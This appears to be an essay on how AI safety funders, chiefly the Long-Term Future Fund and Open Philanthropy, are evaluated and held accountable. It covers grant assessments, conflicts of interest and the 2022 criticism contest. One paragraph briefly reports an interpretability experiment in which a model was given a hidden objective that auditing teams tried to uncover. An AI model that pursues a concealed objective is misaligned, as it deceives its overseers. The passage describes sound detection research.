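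The grants in the top row are successes only by a local measure. One was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at a few cents a view. Sempere added that the grant's value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which he could not measure. He kept most of his assessments private to spare the recipients, and later estimated that the exercise contained two significant mistakes and about six minor ones.

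Later in 2021, Sempere evaluated whole organisations in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* to see how close he could get to numerical estimates. He did not produce any that would let a donor rank the groups as GiveWell ranks charities. To do that, he would have had to put numbers on every remaining uncertainty and convert very different kinds of work into a common unit.

Sempere got furthest with ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear war. ALLFED had published a model giving a 95 per cent chance that extra money for its field would do more good than extra money for AI safety. Sempere put in his own numbers and got 50 per cent. He disagreed strongly with the model but was glad it was definite enough to dispute. He also read testimony to Congress from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank that works on AI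 policy. He found it thoughtful but could not tell whether it had influenced any policy. At Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he thought about five researchers were doing valuable work and 14 were not. Commenters called that judgement "almost unfairly subjective".

Sempere mostly skipped the AI safety groups that a writer known as Larks already covered. For several years, until 2021, Larks published a review of the field's research together with a comparison of the charities behind it. In Eevee's thread, Larks explained that the reviews had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Larks also lacked feedback, though some donors said they had used the reviews, occasionally years afterwards.

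A more recent attempt covers many causes. Scott Alexander runs a small grants programme through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In 2025, *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reported on two rounds that had cost about $3 million. Alexander asked the recipients how they were doing and published their answers with his comments. Some never replied, and he could do little to check the answers he received.

*Mo Putera's Quick takes* quotes at length from Alexander's conclusions, which separate finished achievements from intermediate ones. The first list includes better obstetric care in Nigeria, which saved between a few dozen and a few hundred lives. The AI entry, on the second list, is a lobbying group in Australia that got the government to take the risk more seriously. Alexander guessed that the group had moved the outcome from the 50th percentile to the 60th. He would not count even a new law as an end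 result unless it prevented the catastrophe. Grants outside AI can be hard to assess too. One paid for a survey of attitudes to trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and Alexander could not measure its effect even after the paper was finished.

### The missing evaluator

These were all side projects, and Eevee asked why no organisation did the job full-time, as GiveWell does for global health. Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the LTFF follow-up to Sempere, said that a handful of funders supply nearly all the money, whereas GiveWell serves thousands of small donors who need advice. He also had not seen large funders show much interest in paying for evaluation, and he thought that people who could do it well preferred to make grants or work in the field directly. Another commenter, Jason, added that the best groups would probably get funded anyway, so a recommendation would change little.

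Other answers were about candour. Gooen observed that people in the field are mostly on friendly terms, so there is too little frank criticism. Emre Kaplan suggested that evaluators usually arise to challenge an establishment, and that effective altruists have little urge to challenge one they built themselves.

CEvans gave the more basic reason that nobody can say objectively how much a charity has reduced the risk. An evaluator could only judge people's track records and the quality of their reasoning, which grantmakers already do when they ask donors to trust them. There may be no better method, but that doesn't explain why only grantmakers should use it. A second opinion is useful even when both are subjective, as Sempere's disagreement with ALLFED's model shows. At least one participant said the lack of an evaluator was one reason not to give to such causes.

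Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the LTFF, wanted to fund an evaluator and sketched a calculation it might use. Larsen assumed that the field had so far put in 3,000 person-years, that this work had solved 1 per cent of the technical problem, and that solving the whole problem was half of what humanity needs to survive. On those assumptions, an average researcher's year cuts the risk by 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.7 in a million. Counting only people alive today, that comes to roughly 13,000 lives. Saving that many lives with bed nets would cost $73 million.

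Larsen called the estimate terrible but better than nothing, and thought ten hours' work could improve it a good deal. The 1 per cent is the hardest number to improve because it is an estimate of how much of the problem all the field's work so far has solved. Someone who puts that share at 0.01 per cent gets 130 lives instead of 13,000, and none of the follow-ups described above could show which figure is closer to the truth.

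### The argument in 2026

When Matthews published his retraction in April 2026, one commenter agreed that the AI safety community had been right about the pace of AI, but doubted that it had changed the course of events. The commenter could not name a breakthrough by MIRI or Redwood Research, and thought that companies wanting reliable products would have studied how their models work anyway. Governments, too, might have started paying attention to AI without prompting. The commenter thought Amanda Askell's work on Claude's character sounded good, but might be a "nice and brittle mask".

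A defender answered that the movement had helped to create and staff government AI safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, and programmes such as MATS that train researchers. Many of the people involved, the defender said, had accepted lower pay to do this work. Another commenter objected that these were all intermediate steps between a grant and a safer world, when the sceptic had asked about final results, and that the list did not show what would have happened without the movement. The defender conceded the first point but thought it reasonable to look at intermediate steps, because AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster that anyone could have prevented.

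That reply is fair, but it doesn't address the second point, which researchers could investigate now. They could ask the officials who set up an institute what persuaded them, and ask its staff what they would otherwise be doing. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours already does something similar when it interviews people it has advised and others who can judge their work. Such interviews could show whether a grant helped to create an institute, though not that the institute makes extinction less likely.

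The commenters came closest to discussing evidence when they turned to interpretability, Chris Olah's field. One cited an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The sceptic compared the experiment to killing cancer cells in a petri dish.

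A defender of the field summarised an interview in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda saw meaningful advances but doubted that they would provide a complete solution. The sceptic could accept that and still ask whether companies would have done this work anyway. One commenter compared citations of recent interpretability papers across companies and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind well ahead of most rivals. If companies did this work only because customers want reliable products, the gap should be smaller. The comparison suggests that leaders' beliefs mattered, and several of Anthropic's founders had close ties to effective altruism. The comparison is much weaker evidence that grants made a difference, because Anthropic pays for its own research.

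## Who checks the people who give the money?

A funder that cannot measure how much its grants reduce AI risk can still publish its reasons, disclose conflicts of interest and let outsiders review its decisions. From this, donors can learn whether somebody thought carefully about a grant and whether that person used to work with the recipient, though not whether the grant worked. They need this information most when results are missing, because poor judgement can then go unnoticed for years.

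### The 2018 complaint

In February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs much of the movement's shared infrastructure, launched EA Funds. Donors choose a broad cause, and a specialist picks the grants. In July 2018 Evan Gaensbauer complained on the EA Forum that two of the four funds had given almost nothing away. The Long-Term Future Fund had made one grant, of about $14,000, and was holding more than $1 million. The EA Community Fund had made one grant, of about $83,000, and was holding almost $600,000.

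Nick Beckstead managed both funds alongside his job as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. The managers of the other two funds, for global health and animal welfare, had similar jobs, but they had made large grants that spring and answered donors' questions. Gaensbauer objected to the lack of updates as much as the delay. In April CEA had promised an update within a couple of weeks, but none had appeared. The LTFF's web page also suggested that newer groups would probably get money, while Beckstead had said he had no time to vet unsolicited proposals and would mostly support organisations he already knew. Beckstead replied that he regretted the wording, and that Open Philanthropy could pay for most of the grants he wanted to make.

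In July 2018, Beckstead emptied both funds, dividing about $1.44 million among five organisations, including $488,994 for MIRI and $218,598 for CEA itself (Beckstead 2018). Because they were less short of money than before, he suggested they use the grants to save their employees' time, for example by subsidising childcare or better electronics. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinion of each organisation. One anonymous reader wondered whether the explanation was "a joke or a calculated insult". Gaensbauer didn't think childcare was necessarily a bad use of the money, but pointed out that donors could have guessed these recipients without a fund manager's help.

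CEA's *EA Funds* (2018) announced in August that the funds' balances would appear on the website and that Beckstead was stepping down. CEA had begun looking for successors in late May, so the complaint does not explain his departure. In October CEA appointed a team of five to run the LTFF, set three grant rounds a year and promised to publish the team's reasoning. It acknowledged that feedback from donors and the community had inspired much of this. The changes made the fund more open but gave donors no evidence about what its grants achieved.

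The new team had ties of its own. Its chair, Matt Fallshaw, disclosed in the comments that MIRI projects took up almost half of his working time and that he had recently left MIRI's board. He had chosen his colleagues partly for their connections to likely recipients. Another commenter argued that independent researchers should assess research proposals, as in medicine. Fallshaw said the team would consult experts when it lacked the knowledge to judge. Connections help a fund find good applicants but also make it harder to turn them down.

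### Grants and friendships

A commenter with experience in airborne disease later broadened the complaint, writing that effective altruists tend to fund friends, or friends of friends, instead of seeking out the leading experts. The commenter added that EA Funds had no real system for preventing such conflicts of interest, but worried less about the global health and animal welfare funds, because stronger evidence in those areas makes it harder to argue that a friend's project is the best use of the money.

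Somebody from the fund found this criticism too general to act on, and asked the critic to name a pandemic grant that the fund should have refused, or one it rejected but should have made. The critic offered to talk privately but would not dispute particular grants in public. The request was reasonable, since nobody can investigate an accusation without a specific example. But in a small field, anyone who names a bad grant is publicly criticizing a colleague, and the critic may need the same funder's help later. Ozzie Gooen has remarked that possible evaluators are mostly friends of the people they would judge, and the same applies to informal critics.

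Better evidence comes from people who ran the fund. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), by its departing chair, Asya Bergal, describes a fund that had outgrown its staff. It made 34 grants worth $1.3 million in 2020 and 263 worth $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Its managers generally worked on it for three to ten hours a week. By default, one manager assessed each application and Bergal was the second reader.

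A former manager added in the comments that colleagues with so little time relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. This manager had left for other reasons, but did not return, partly because they were sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". This could happen without anyone deliberately favouring a friend, because a busy manager trusts a familiar name and, without results to look at, never finds out what the strangers would have done with the money.

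The fund was also becoming less open. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports on grants, and a database replaced them. She had also let recipients stay out of the public record, and 11 per cent of the money recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants that the fund did not report. She still defended these changes, which she thought allowed the fund to make more and better grants, but she was sorry that it had published so few reports.

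Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy, which helped to finance the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). In August 2023 EA Funds announced a plan to depend less on Open Philanthropy. To help with the change, Open Philanthropy would give the LTFF $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. More independence would let the fund disagree with its largest backer, but it would then answer mainly to small donors, who know much less about its work.

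### Paying for criticism

In 2022 the movement held a contest for criticism of itself. The judges received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. Alex Bates won the largest award, $25,000, for a pair of entries. Bates had rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, found minor errors, and argued that its worst fault was the lack of any formal analysis of uncertainty. The judges admired the work but were unsure whether it should change GiveWell's recommendations. They also doubted that its lessons applied to areas where measurement is less central.

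Bates could not have rebuilt an AI safety fund's model, because no such fund had published one. The contest's judges noted that openness makes an organisation easier to criticise usefully, and gave GiveWell as an example. Entrants to a contest like this therefore tend to find the most faults in open funders.

Few entries in the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022) were directly about AI safety money. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, by weeatquince, is the one listed title that mentions the fund, and it won neither a first nor a second prize. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing an influential forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Her review bears on how urgent the cause is, but not on who gets the grants.

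Several other entries came closer to the question of who checks the funders:

- Nuño Sempere won $5,000 for a review of $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform. He estimated that it had done less good than the funder's global health grants. At least one judge thought that his account of the funder's motives insinuated too much.
- An anonymous writer won $5,000 for a review of CEA that found too few staff, too few evaluations of its projects and poor public communication. Judges with ties to CEA stood aside. One judge pointed out that the review was possible largely because CEA had been open about its work.
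- Peter Wildeford's *21 criticisms of EA I'm thinking about* complained, among other things, that people who build the movement do not measure what they achieve.
- Abraham Rowe listed critiques that Rowe wanted others to write, including ones about the concentration of funding decisions in a few hands and people's fear of criticising leaders. Readers made it one of the most upvoted posts under the contest's tag.

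Michael Nielsen, who also won $5,000, gave the name "EA judo" to a habit that can make all such criticism harmless. A defender answers an objection by saying that the critic has merely shown how to do good more effectively, and so has strengthened the case for effective altruism. If someone shows that a fund favours its managers' friends, the defender can agree, add that the movement exists to find better ways to give, and leave the fund as it was. The defender may be sincere, but the fund has not been held to account unless somebody changes a decision.

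The contest had a similar weakness, because the movement chose the judges. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered a critique of the contest itself, the judges admitted that they all had a conflict of interest and gave it an honourable mention. One judge liked Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism.

One losing entry in the contest argued that the movement had not faced the conflicts of interest created by its dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It cited the flattering coverage he received from 80,000 Hours. One judge thought the entry worth highlighting. When the organisers announced the winners in October 2022, a reader asked why nobody had shown more curiosity about where Bankman-Fried's fortune came from. FTX collapsed the following month, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

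### Strangers and friends

FTX's collapse also cut short an argument about how easy money was affecting the movement. The blogger jenn returned to it in December 2025 in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, as employees of AI companies prepared to give away large sums. The essay quotes an April 2022 post about people who boasted of winning grants by pretending to care about a cause, and about online groups that shared ways to game the application process. These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how often such things happened.

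One commenter explained that the problem is hard to avoid because funders hope to find their hits among untested people with new ideas, whose applications are also the hardest to judge and the easiest to fake. The commenter noted that many organisations respond by giving only to friends or to people they have found themselves. This protects them against strangers who lie, but gives friends an even greater advantage. The commenter suggested asking applicants for proof of original work on the problem, which a stranger can supply as easily as a friend.

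### A rejected applicant's survey

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group that lobbied the US Congress, examined the careers of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF, Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Six of them had worked for mainstream charities, and none seemed to have made grants at a traditional foundation. The survey relied on LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, so it could have missed someone. CAIP's head also had a personal stake, because all five funders had refused to fund CAIP and it had closed for lack of money.

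The rejections CAIP received are still useful evidence. In its final email, Open Philanthropy doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" without explaining how it had assessed them, and seemed to address only three of its six published criteria. Longview said little more than that it had seen more promising opportunities. LTFF managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and at one point funded those that averaged more than 2.9, but the fund did not specify what would earn a given score.

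CAIP's head previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance, and the final scores were public. CAIP's head argued that AI safety funders should publish something similar, but could still overrule a score if they explained why.

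One grantmaker objected that applicants would focus on scoring points. A lobbying group scored on its number of meetings could simply meet more unimportant congressional staff. CAIP's head replied that funders could score the quality of the meetings too. Somebody would still have to judge what makes a meeting good, but the rubric would put that judgement in writing, where a rejected applicant could challenge it. Rubrics also suit homelessness work better than lobbying, because a home is the result the funder wants, while a meeting in Congress is only an intermediate step.

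CAIP's head sent the five funders a draft a week before publishing it. Several corrected factual errors, but none of the corrections changed the main argument. An LTFF manager had already denied that any functional fund uses formal criteria, although CAIP's head could cite several foundations that do. Separately, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog tried on Open Philanthropy's behalf to clear up "misconceptions" about its AI grants, but did not expect to have much time for readers' comments.

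### What openness costs

The funders' main defence is lack of time. If explaining each of the LTFF's 263 grants took an hour, a full-time employee could finish in about six and a half weeks, which is not long for a fund giving away $9.1 million. A manager who worked on the fund for five hours a week would need a year. The managers therefore have a better excuse than the fund, which could have hired someone to do the writing. Open Philanthropy has even less of an excuse. CAIP's head calculated that about half a per cent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants would pay for a couple of full-time employees to design and explain its criteria.

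The other defence is that publication can expose applicants. Someone planning to change careers may not want an employer to know, and few people want a funder to publish its reasons for thinking them mediocre. Bergal believed that promising privacy attracted better applications. But the LTFF was already naming the recipients of 89 per cent of its money, so privacy cannot explain why it stopped publishing detailed reasons for those grants.

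Funders can also disclose a good deal without exposing anyone. *David Kristoffersson's quick takes* suggests that funders with no time for individual feedback share statistics about applications. Funders could also report how many grants went to managers' friends or former colleagues, and whether those managers took part in the decision. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes a public database of AI safety projects with reviewers' opinions, so that funders no longer have to investigate the same field separately.

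The LTFF's announcement in August 2026 that it was closing showed how narrowly a fund can understand a conflict of interest. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8 million will go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that the LTFF manager Oliver Habryka had just started. The platform waived its 5 per cent fee, worth up to $140,000, to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter welcomed this but said the larger conflict was that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if the funders acknowledged it.

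The managers also gave a reason for leaving that shows how outside control can hinder good grantmaking. After EA Funds merged with CEA, EA Funds put every grant through an internal CEA review that included due diligence and legal compliance. The manager who announced the closure wrote that some of the most exciting grants were also the riskiest for CEA, and that this had begun to influence which applications the manager would consider. A review meant to protect CEA from legal and reputational trouble can block a good but unusual grant and approve a safe one that achieves nothing.

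The remaining quarter of the LTFF's money, about $0.9 million, will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched with a full-time team. The fund has a new name because the LTFF's managers thought that their record reflected their own judgement and that their successors should earn their own reputation.

Giving What We Can, the organisation behind the 10 per cent pledge, carries out external reviews of funds. In 2023 it evaluated the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and decided to rely on both. For the Longview review, its researchers read private documents, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants, so they could check decisions without exposing applicants. Giving What We Can is not fully independent, because it belongs to the same movement as the funds it reviews. But it distributes donors' money and can withhold it from a fund that fails the review.

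Both funds are now closing. Giving What We Can's researchers report in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that they approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for review, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. They will hold back at least part of the money donors have given since October until they do more reviews in early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to let them evaluate the Transformative AI Fund then, because by that time the fund should have made enough grants to judge.
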